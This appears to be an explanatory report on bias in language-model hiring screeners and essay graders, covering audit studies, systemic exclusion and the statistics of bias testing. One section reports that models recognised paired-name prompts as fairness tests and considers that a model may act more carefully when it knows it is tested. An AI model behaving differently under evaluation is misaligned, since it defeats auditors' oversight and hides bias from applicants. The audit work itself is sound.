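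Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two invented applicants, and the model had to choose which one to interview. One applicant stayed the same, while the other appeared in eight versions that varied the name, to suggest a white or Black man or woman, and the graduation year, to imply an age under 35 or over 45. The researchers used ten vacancies in each of 76 graduate occupations. For each vacancy, they ran every version of the applicant twenty times, listing the altered applicant first in half the runs. Each model version therefore made 121,600 choices.

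The table shows how much each signal changed an applicant's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, averaged across the ten models and adjusted for how well the applicants matched the vacancy.

| Signal | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Woman's name | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Over 45 | −2.1 | −5.7 |

The penalty for older applicants grew by 3.6 points with post-training. It grew in eight of the ten models and ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points in the post-trained versions. The average penalty in these versions is larger than the racial gap Kline and colleagues measured among human employers, but the comparison is imperfect because the models chose between two applicants, while the employers decided whether to call one back.

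The makers of one model, Olmo, published versions from several stages of its training, so the researchers could see when the age penalty grew. It rose from 5.1 points to 10.1 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good replies, and then hardly changed. The same stage did the most to make the model choose applicants whose job titles and skills suited the vacancy. This is evidence from one model, but if others follow the same pattern, developers can't simply drop that stage to reduce the age penalty.

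The experiment may also overstate the penalty for real older applicants. The profiles gave a current job title, a degree, a university and some skills, but no earlier jobs. A project estimator who graduated in 1991 therefore had the same title as one who graduated in 2021, with no record of the extra thirty years of work. A model might take this as a sign of a stalled career. A real résumé would normally show the extra experience, which could reduce the penalty. However, many people do the same job well for decades, and a screener that penalizes them for this will mostly reject older people.

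In most of the models Bone and colleagues tested, post-training doesn't explain why Black and female names did slightly better, although Gaebler and colleagues had suspected that it caused the preference for women and non-white applicants. The base models already favoured women by 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 after post-training. The average change on race came mostly from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose base versions favoured white names by about 7 points. Post-training removed nearly all of that preference, so it can correct a strong bias. Without these two models, the average change on race is close to zero.

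### Rejection by nearly every screener

One employer's bias harms an applicant less if other employers decide differently. If most employers use similar models, the same person may be rejected everywhere, which researchers call systemic exclusion. Bone and colleagues counted applicants as systemically excluded when at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the runs. This happened to 5.6% of applicants with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

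Models can reject the same applicant because they all judge the person less qualified or because they share a bias. The researchers measured these separately. For shared judgement, they averaged each applicant's results over all eight versions, which removes the effects of name and age, and measured how closely these averages correlated between pairs of models. For shared bias, they compared models only on how their results differed between versions of the same applicant. Post-training raised the average correlation between models by 0.377 for shared judgement and by 0.092 for shared bias.

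The models came to agree much more about which applicant was stronger and only slightly more about which groups to favour. The first change accounts for most of the rise in exclusion, and it isn't necessarily bad. If ten models always identified the better applicant, they would all reject the weaker one, and half of the applicants would count as excluded. But agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, since they could all favour certain universities or job titles that have little to do with ability. The study measured an applicant's fit by how similar the embeddings of the profile and the vacancy were, which is a weak test of who would do the job well.

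The shared bias affects who gets excluded. With the post-trained models, 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained models. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the highest rate fell from nearly three times the lowest to less than twice the lowest.

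These percentages don't predict how many people would be shut out of work. All ten models compared each applicant with the same single rival, whereas a real job seeker meets different rivals at each employer. The exclusion rates also depend heavily on the method. When the researchers had the models rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the eight groups' exclusion rates were between 0.4% and 0.9% for base models and between 47% and 55% for post-trained ones. Post-training increased exclusion and the age penalty under both methods, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

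Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million real applications by 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all screened with one company's tool. Nothing in the account suggests that the tool was a large language model. People who applied for several jobs were rejected from all of them more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Among those who sent four applications, 10% were rejected every time. The researchers found no such excess in the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, in which each company made its own decisions.

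They take this contrast as a sign that reliance on a single vendor shuts people out. It may be, but the two sets of applicants differed. Kline and colleagues invented applicants of similar quality. Real applicants vary, and a poorly qualified person who applies for four jobs will probably get four rejections even if four separate recruiters decide. A fairer test would compare the same real applicants at employers that share a vendor and employers that don't.

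### Gaps that cancel out

In the same study, the researchers found no adverse impact by race when they pooled all the jobs. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a job in which the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. Pooling can hide such failures because a tool that recommends many Black applicants for warehouse jobs and few for finance jobs can have an overall rate that looks acceptable. These are differences in selection rates, so they don't show that the tool treated equally qualified people differently.

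*Automating inequality?*, which researchers at Bocconi University published in PNAS in November 2026, found a similar effect for gender under controlled conditions. Elass (2024) preregistered the experiment in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan was to have models write and screen résumés after telling them that the applicant was a woman, that he was a man, or nothing about gender. Six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then scored the applicants and recommended salaries (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*).

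Across all the occupations, women and men scored almost the same, but the models favored whichever gender already dominated an occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and about 2.7% higher where women hold more than 80%.

Even a difference of 2.7% can affect who gets through. In a simulated first round of hiring in the most male-dominated occupations, women's chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass, women's average score has to be only 0.12 standard deviations below men's to produce that gap. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), calls the differences small but adds that a tool can apply them to thousands or even millions of applications.

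The models showed gender bias both when they wrote résumés and when they scored them. In résumés written for women, they more often mentioned friendliness and helping colleagues. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to predict from the remaining text whether a model had written the résumé for a woman or a man. The program was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The models also scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, so a woman could lose out at both stages.

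Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the 81% applies to the text in this experiment, not to how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. The models had to invent much of what they wrote, and they filled the gaps with stereotypes. The differences in the text shrank when the researchers supplied details of the applicant's education and experience, as a real applicant normally would. The bias in scoring remained even then, so it probably matters more to an employer than the differences in the text.

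When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models also recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where the real pay gap is especially large, the difference could reach about $186. So a model may score women as highly as men on average and still suggest paying them less.

A 2025 study in *Nature* found that stereotypes about age and gender occur together. ChatGPT wrote nearly 17,300 résumés for each gender, using 16 women's and 16 men's names across 54 occupations (Science News, *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*). It made the women younger and less experienced, then scored their résumés lower. Older men received higher ratings (Stanford University, 2025).

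This doesn't necessarily contradict the penalty for older applicants in Bone and colleagues' experiment, because the résumés weren't comparable. The résumés ChatGPT wrote for older men listed more experience, while Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year. A model could well reward a long career and also penalize an early graduation date. Similarly, women's lower scores could come from the weaker résumés ChatGPT wrote for them rather than from bias in its scoring.

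### Why the studies disagree

Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted each other because models favour women in some occupations and men in others. This may be partly right. Gaebler and colleagues used teaching jobs, most of which women hold in the United States. Gao and colleagues selected adverts with titles such as "coordinator" and "assistant", jobs that women also tend to hold. If models favour women for jobs that women usually do, both studies would find an advantage for women whatever the models did for other jobs.

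However, occupation can't explain why the models in Gao and colleagues' test differed from one another, because they all screened for the same jobs. It also doesn't fit Bone and colleagues' results very well, because women had a small advantage even though the 76 occupations included more than a dozen kinds of engineer. *FAIRE* (2025) found something like the reverse of the PNAS pattern. With GPT-4o, women scored higher than men as engineers, IT workers and chefs, and lower as teachers, HR staff and healthcare workers. All of these differences were below 0.2 points on scores that averaged just over 4, so they may be noise, and they nearly cancelled out when averaged over the ten careers.

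The generation of the model clearly matters, since no later model in Gao and colleagues' test behaved like GPT-3.5-turbo. But studies disagree about GPT-3.5-turbo itself. Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no and found that it favoured men by 1.92 points, while An and colleagues asked it for scores and found that women scored higher. OpenAI also updated the model several times under the same name, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

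An's finding that Black men are disadvantaged may have been specific to the models of that time. When Bone and colleagues analysed each combination of race, gender and age separately, younger Black men did at least as well as younger white men in all ten post-trained models. Those models are newer but fairly small, so large commercial models may still disadvantage Black men.

A gap can also depend on whether the model compares résumés or rates each one separately. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on 70 professions. The models favoured women's names when they had to choose between a man's and a woman's résumé, but the difference nearly disappeared when they rated each résumé separately. A model that has to choose one résumé can't declare a tie, so a very slight preference can decide the choice every time.

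Associations between names and occupations may explain the strong preference for white names in Wilson and Caliskan's study. The name is part of the text that an embedding model compares with the job description, so any such association directly affects the ranking. Training a chat model to avoid discriminatory answers does not prevent this in a ranking by embeddings.

How race or gender is signalled can also affect the results. When the PNAS experiment replaced the stated gender with a man's or woman's name, five of the six models recommended lower salaries for women in high-gap occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended higher ones. Names can also suggest age and social class. The list that Bone and colleagues took from Kline and colleagues includes Lori, Todd and Misty, which few people born after 2000 have, so these names look odd beside a recent graduation year. A gap between Lakisha Washington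 and Emily Schneider could reflect assumptions about their families' social class, although the effect on Black applicants would be the same.

Some of the differences may also be artefacts of how the auditors built their tests, but several methods support a few conclusions. Recent chat models more often favour women than men on average, though usually only slightly, and they haven't shown the large advantage for white names found in the embedding study. The penalty for older applicants appeared both when models chose between two people and when they rated each separately, but only one research team has measured it on this scale.

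### Disability, religion, caste and nationality

The large audits varied race, gender and sometimes age, so they can't show whether models discriminate on other grounds. Glazko and colleagues (2024) tested for disability bias in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They added a disability-related scholarship, award, conference panel and organisation membership to versions of a researcher's CV. These versions kept everything in the original, so they should have ranked higher, but GPT-4 ranked them first in only about a quarter of 60 comparisons.

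That effect is far larger than any of the racial gaps in Gao and colleagues' test. But it comes from one person's CV, one job and a model that is now several generations old, so its size may not hold for other applicants or current models. The method is still useful because an applicant's disability is more likely to show in a scholarship or a membership than in a name.

Some of the evidence on race may also reflect reactions to religion. The Black names that Bone and colleagues used include Hakim, Kareem and the surname Muhammad, which a model could associate with Islam. The white surnames include Yoder, Stoltzfus and Hershberger, which are common among the Amish and Mennonites. If models react to religion, the study can't separate that reaction from the effect of race. A direct test would use names or memberships to vary the religion signaled while keeping race the same.

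*"They are uncultured"* (Dammu et al., 2024) had eight models write conversations between colleagues about whether to hire an applicant. Seven of the models produced harmful remarks about the applicant's group, and the remarks were more extreme in conversations about caste than in those about race. This suggests that developers have paid more attention to American forms of prejudice. But a model that writes dialogue for a prejudiced character may still score applicants fairly.

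The evidence on nationality is also indirect. Rozado cites earlier research in which ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA recommended jobs to people of different backgrounds and tended to suggest low-paid work to Mexicans. Recommending jobs is a different task from screening applicants. Résumés usually reveal nationality through foreign degrees and employers, and a model may have less information about a university in Puebla than about one in Ohio. It could score the Puebla graduates lower for that reason, and swapping only the names on American résumés would not reveal this penalty.

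## Testing a grader or screener for bias

An employer or school that wants to know whether its scorer is biased has to test it, because results from another model, prompt or group of applicants may not apply. The usual test for a screener is the paired audit.

### Running a paired audit

If the bus company wants to check whether its prompt treats Black and white applicants for the payroll job alike, it needs something on the résumé to signal race. The simplest signal is the name. Each name also suggests an age and a social class, so the test needs several names per group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used 40 full names from a database that other researchers had validated, five for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

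Other parts of a résumé can signal an applicant's background as well as the name. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 Australian résumés and gave each a closing section on community work and interests. Different versions of that section suggested one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds, with cues that ranged from explicit to subtle. When asked to name the applicant's background, every language model was right if the cues were explicit. When they were subtle, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%. An audit that uses a faint signal may therefore find no bias because the model didn't recognize the signal, so it is worth asking the model in a separate chat to guess the applicant's background.

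The company then makes copies of real or realistic résumés that differ only in the signal. Every résumé has to appear under each group's names equally often, which is easy to get wrong. In a side test Vohra and Ravikiran ran to see whether rewording the prompt mattered, the schedule that assigned names to applications gave the Black names weaker ones. Under one rewording, Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and white names 3.43, but the difference vanished when the researchers compared scores for the same applications.

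Some of the résumés should be borderline, because a screener that accepts everyone will give both groups the same results no matter how biased it is. Most of the models Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted every applicant, so we can learn almost nothing about bias from their yes-or-no answers.

The test should use the same prompt, model version and settings as the real screening, including any information about the employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that four models showed very little bias in a simple test. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture from its public careers page, all four became biased, in one case favouring Black applicants by 11%.

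Whether a model is allowed to declare a tie can also change the result of a bias test. Chen and Xiao also had models choose between pairs of résumés. When the prompt forbade ties, applicants from other backgrounds appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants, which would normally indicate severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

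Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 figure spurious. That is fair if the figure is meant to describe the models' preferences, but some hiring software forbids ties, so the applicants it screens would face the forced choice. The effect on them would probably be smaller, because two real applicants are seldom as alike as two copies of one résumé. Employers should test whichever format they use.

### Counting the pairs that split

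The company submits the two copies of each résumé in separate chats and counts the pairs in which one gets a "yes" and the other a "no". If the name makes no difference, a split pair is equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split pairs depart from an even division:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white name got a "yes", and *c* is the number in which only the Black name did. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. If the name makes no difference, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

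In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 pairs favoured the white name and 443 the Black name. The statistic is (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, so chance is not a credible explanation. For GPT-5.4-mini, 871 pairs favoured the white name and 904 the Black name. The statistic is (33 − 1)² / 1,775, or about 0.6, and chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large.

The callback gap measures how large the difference is, and here it is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The statistic can't be used for this because it grows with the number of pairs.

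McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job advert, and pairs for the same advert may tend to split the same way. To account for this, they used a bootstrap. They drew 6,006 adverts at random from their list of 6,006, with repeats allowed, recalculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, which is a reasonable range for the true gap.

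If the screener gives ratings, the company can average the difference within each pair and calculate a standard error for that average. In either case, random variation between runs will produce different results within some pairs. This variation doesn't favour either group in the long run, but it makes a real gap harder to detect.

A small audit can easily miss a gap like GPT-3.5-turbo's. With 200 pairs, about 12 would split, perhaps eight in favour of the white name and four in favour of the Black name. The statistic would be (4 − 1)² / 12, or 0.75, which is too small to be evidence of bias. An 80% chance of detecting that gap requires a little over 1,000 pairs, ideally from many different résumés. At the price Anzenberg and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, that would cost less than $25, so few employers would need to stop at 200 to save money.

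### An audit of five models

Vohra and Ravikiran set out to explain why audits disagree. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If the same reversal happened in hiring, it could explain many of the conflicting results.

The researchers took 12 applications in each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and tested each application with all 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 397B). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

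The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each area and each form of question, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. Testing 36 differences at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if the models had no bias, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear.

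The closest thing to a bias was a slight advantage for Black names in the ratings. The advantage was 0.047 points on the five-point scale in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that this could be a small but real preference. It would rarely matter to an applicant, because most scores are whole numbers, so 0.047 amounts to one extra point for about one applicant in 21.

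The order of the applications had a clearer effect. In the ranking task, the first application listed finished 0.11 positions higher on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups, but both figures are uncertain enough that the group difference could be the larger of the two. The paper's title implies that the design of an audit determines its result, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

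### When the model can tell it is a test

Some of the groups of four contained the same application under four names, one for each racial or ethnic group. Every model rated the four as tied every time. The models also tied every group in which the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties between names may not mean that the models detected a test of racial bias and avoided showing a preference. Since the prompt allowed ties, a tie may simply have been the right answer for otherwise identical applications.

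The models could recognise these tests. In a new chat, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. The models identified the four-name comparisons as fairness tests 100% of the time when given a list of possible answers, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

The researchers also built disguised comparisons, in which the four applications differed in quality and the names rotated among them. When choosing from the list of answers, the models identified 70% of these comparisons as fairness tests. But they also chose that answer for 74% of similar comparisons that involved no difference in race or gender, so the list probably prompted it. When answering in their own words, the models described only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, and they never described an individual application that way.

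A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it is with real applicants, so a prompt that shows one résumé under four names is a poor audit. It also produces only ties. Submitting each copy in a separate chat avoids both problems. A model that identifies a request as a test when asked may not have done so while ranking, so these percentages don't show how much recognition changed the results.

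### What a null result rules out

An audit that finds no gap may have been unable to detect one. Its detection floor is the smallest gap it would have a good chance (usually 80%) of finding. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 times the standard error.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's planned hiring rankings, the standard error for the comparison of Black and white names was 0.090 positions, so the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was about 0.25 positions. The largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was 0.067. The hiring test could have missed a penalty almost four times as large, so its lack of a significant result was very weak evidence against bias.

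The researchers therefore collected 3,000 more rankings and ran an equivalence test. Where an ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, an equivalence test checks whether they rule out gaps larger than some margin, which researchers should choose in advance. The margin here was 0.067 positions. With the extra data, the estimated gap was 0.008 and its 90% interval stayed within 0.052 of zero, so a penalty as large as the published one was very unlikely. The researchers disclosed that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first result, but the margin was fixed before the new test.

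The team could not rule out the same penalty in lending or triage, where the smallest effects it could detect were 0.13 and 0.23 positions. "No bias found" therefore rules out a different size of bias in each of the three areas, even though the same team tested the same models in the same way.

Another check is to plant disparities of known size and see whether the analysis recovers them. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish either from zero. The analysis clearly works for large gaps, but the disputed gaps are small.

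Planting gaps in the results tests the statistics but not whether the model read the résumés properly. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, used a positive control to confirm that the models responded to real differences in applicants' quality. The bus company could do the same by adding two years of payroll experience to one copy of each résumé. If the scores don't change, the company has no reason to trust an audit that finds that changing the name makes no difference.

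In the same audit, the researchers then tried to provoke bias by making the applicants weaker, loosening the prompt and adding the kind of language about "culture fit" that employers use. Bias by race and gender stayed very small. Most of the models' apparent preference for more experienced applicants came from how the researchers had built the résumés, but a modest preference remained when the prompt was casual. The one downloadable model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

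This is more reassuring than a single null result because the researchers looked for bias under conditions likely to bring it out. The finding that a company's own details can make models biased still stands, since the two studies used different models and prompts, so an employer needs to test its own prompt.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result has limits. Most of the estimates average over five models, so a one-point gap in a single model would move the average by only 0.2 points. In hiring, the yes-or-no answers for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, with so little uncertainty that changing the name on an application can almost never have changed the answer. That may be because the names didn't influence the models, or because few of the 12 applications were borderline. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. In a small rerun with two models, turning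 it on shrank the slight rating advantage for Black names from 0.075 points to 0.009, so an employer who uses reasoning may get different results.

### The four-fifths rule and what pooling hides

A paired audit uses documents made for the test, but an employer can also examine outcomes for its real applicants, usually by comparing selection rates between groups. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

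With few applicants, a low ratio can easily be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore follow the common practice of also requiring a statistically significant difference:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

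Suppose an employer uses one screener for two jobs, with these results:

| | Group X | Group Y | Y's rate ÷ X's rate | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Position B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 70 of 150 (46.7%) | 71 of 150 (47.3%) | 1.01 | −0.1 |

Group Y has a lower pass rate than group X at both positions, yet its overall pass rate is slightly higher. This is because two-thirds of group Y applied for position A, where most people pass, while two-thirds of group X applied for position B, where most people fail. An auditor who saw only the overall rates in the bottom row would miss group Y's lower pass rate at each position.

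The ratio is below 0.8 at both positions, but the difference is statistically significant only at position A. At position B, 11 people in group Y passed, compared with the 15 who would have passed at group X's rate, and a shortfall of four could easily be due to chance. Real data often have this problem, which is one reason to run paired audits as well. Wharton's research magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that the impact ratios in Gaebler and colleagues' study showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers then tested for bias by changing the names and pronouns in the applications.

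Unlike a name swap, impact ratios reflect everything in the real applications. But a low ratio can't distinguish unfair screening from a difference in the groups' qualifications.

The rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the guidelines' reading of employment law unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency planned for the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines.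 The rule's arithmetic will still be useful to employers even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The pooling problem also occurs in real hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The Stanford HAI article on racial bias and systemic rejection is based on these data.

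Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The program then recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. Because these programs were not language models and didn't read résumés, the findings don't show that a language model would have the same biases, but the statistical problems would be the same for any screener.

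Across all the jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. These positions received 26% of Black people's applications and 15% of Asian people's, which Stanford HAI's article wrongly describes as shares of applicants. Among Black applicants, 31% applied to at least one such position.

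Even grouping similar jobs together hid most of the adverse impact. Among management jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, although 15% of the positions showed adverse impact against them. A grouped ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had very few positions. This matters in practice because the official example for New York City's required audits appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

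pymetrics also tried to remove bias from every program before using it, and the games contained no names or other obvious signs of race. Neither precaution prevented adverse impact. However, the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say how much of the disparity was error. They also can't tell whether another screener could have served the employers equally well with less of it.

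Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether the software rejected the same people repeatedly more often than chance would predict. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and decide independently, they will both reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The pymetrics programs rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, about 3% of people with four applications would be rejected every time, and almost nobody with ten. In fact, 10% of people with four applications and 4% of those with ten were rejected every time. The researchers used each job's actual rejection rate instead of the average, and still found more repeated rejections than chance would predict.

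Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once carried those results into every application during that time. Also, 42 of the programs served more than one employer, so an applicant who failed one of these at one company would fail it at any other company that used it.

When the researchers had 495 of the programs assess a sample of 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But applicants don't apply everywhere. In a simulation based on the kinds of jobs they might plausibly have sought, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

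It is less clear how much harm is done when firms share an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. That is true if the number of jobs is fixed, but the same ten people may lose out in every round of hiring, which leaves them worse off than if a different ten lost out each time. The paper also considers the worry that a shared algorithm would shut out a whole race or gender. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are to share that bias, but separate algorithms can still exclude the group's members in other ways.

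### Testing a grader

A teacher can run the name test on a grader by submitting the same essay under different names. But a grader is more likely to react to the writing style than to the name, and style is harder to change without changing anything else. Rewriting an essay in the style of a second-language student can also weaken the argument or make it vaguer, and the result reflects the rewriter's idea of how such students write.

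Jadhav and colleagues used rewrites of this kind in the experiment where they found penalties for slang and non-native phrasing in essays. Their own marks for the original answers ranged from 7 to 10, so the experiment didn't cover weak or average work.

It also lacked a successful positive control in mathematics, where the models showed almost no penalty for style. Both models gave most mathematics answers near-perfect scores, and their scores had almost no correlation with the researchers' marks. A grader that gives nearly everyone full marks has little room to penalise style, so the small penalty is weak evidence that the models grade mathematics fairly.

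The alternative to rewriting essays is to compare the model's scores on real, unaltered essays with human scores. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) lists three standard measures. Overall score accuracy measures how much of the variation in the squared difference between model and human scores is explained by the students' group. Overall score difference uses the signed difference instead, so it can show whether the model is too harsh or too generous to a group. Conditional score difference compares groups after allowing for the human score.

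The last two measures can give different results when a model's scores span a narrower range than human scores. Suppose a model gives every essay half its human score plus 1.5 points. Group A's essays all have a human score of 4, so the model gives them 3.5, which is half a point too low. Group B's essays all have a human score of 2, so the model gives them 2.5, which is half a point too high. The overall score difference therefore suggests a bias of one point in favour of group B. But the model would give the same score to any two essays with the same human score, whichever group wrote them, so the conditional score difference is zero. Reporting both measures helps distinguish bias against a group from a fault that affects everyone.

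Testing bodies also use a more elaborate method, many-facet Rasch measurement, which treats the model as one marker among several. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance of an essay receiving a score of *k* instead of *k* − 1:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = quality of the essay − severity of the marker − difficulty of reaching *k*

Because several markers score the same essays, a statistical model can estimate each marker's severity separately from the quality of the writing. Adding a term for each combination of marker and group then shows whether a marker is harsher on one group than on the others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to more than 100,000 scores, with every language model marking every essay repeatedly. Averaging two runs usually made a language model's scores quite consistent. But the language models were less accurate than a second trained human on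 three of four sets of American school essays and on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

All these methods inherit any bias in the human scores. A style-swapping test avoids this problem but depends on artificial rewrites. If both kinds of test show a penalty for the same group, the penalty is much less likely to be an artifact of the method.

### Biases that an audit can miss

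Auditors can compare selection rates only for groups that were recorded. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and they think their figures understate the problem. They had no results for disability, religion or caste. Even with complete records, an employer with 400 applicants might have only three who are deaf, which is too few for selection rates to show whether the screener treats deaf people fairly.

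A paired audit can test for bias against a small group, since the auditor can make as many test résumés as needed. But the auditor has to choose the right signal to vary. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés designed for Singapore that had no names but included hobbies, activities and languages that hinted at the applicant's background. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Men's résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers got better results than women's with Malay or Indian ones. An audit that only put different names on copies of the same résumé would have missed any effect of the hobbies and languages.

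Some groups that are treated unfairly have no standard label. A screener might reject people who describe their work in the vocabulary of one region, or whose careers have a gap from when their children were small. If the application form doesn't ask about region or children, comparing selection rates by race and gender may not reveal this bias. Swapping the names on résumés won't reveal it either, because both copies contain the regional phrase or the gap.

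## Reducing bias by changing the prompt or the document

Few teachers or recruiters can retrain the model they use, but they can change the instructions, examples and document they give it. To find out whether a change helps, they need to run the same bias test with and without it. Jadhav and colleagues found that models penalised informal essays despite an instruction not to. They never ran the test without that instruction, so it may have had no effect or prevented a larger penalty.

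### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested one such sentence on seven models, using 120 real résumés from 24 fields. Some versions had men's or women's names, and others had neutral names followed by pronouns. The models rated how qualified each applicant was, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary. Overall, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most offered women less pay, with a gap of under three cents on the dollar across all industries.

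The researchers then added a line telling the models to uphold the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly, but it did not reliably reduce the gender differences. However, their measure of bias is a poor guide to the size of any change. For each comparison, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if gender had no effect, and subtracted it from 1. A gap with a p-value of 0.01 therefore counts as 0.99 and an overwhelming gap as 1.00, so a prompt that shrank a huge gap to a small one would hardly change the measure.

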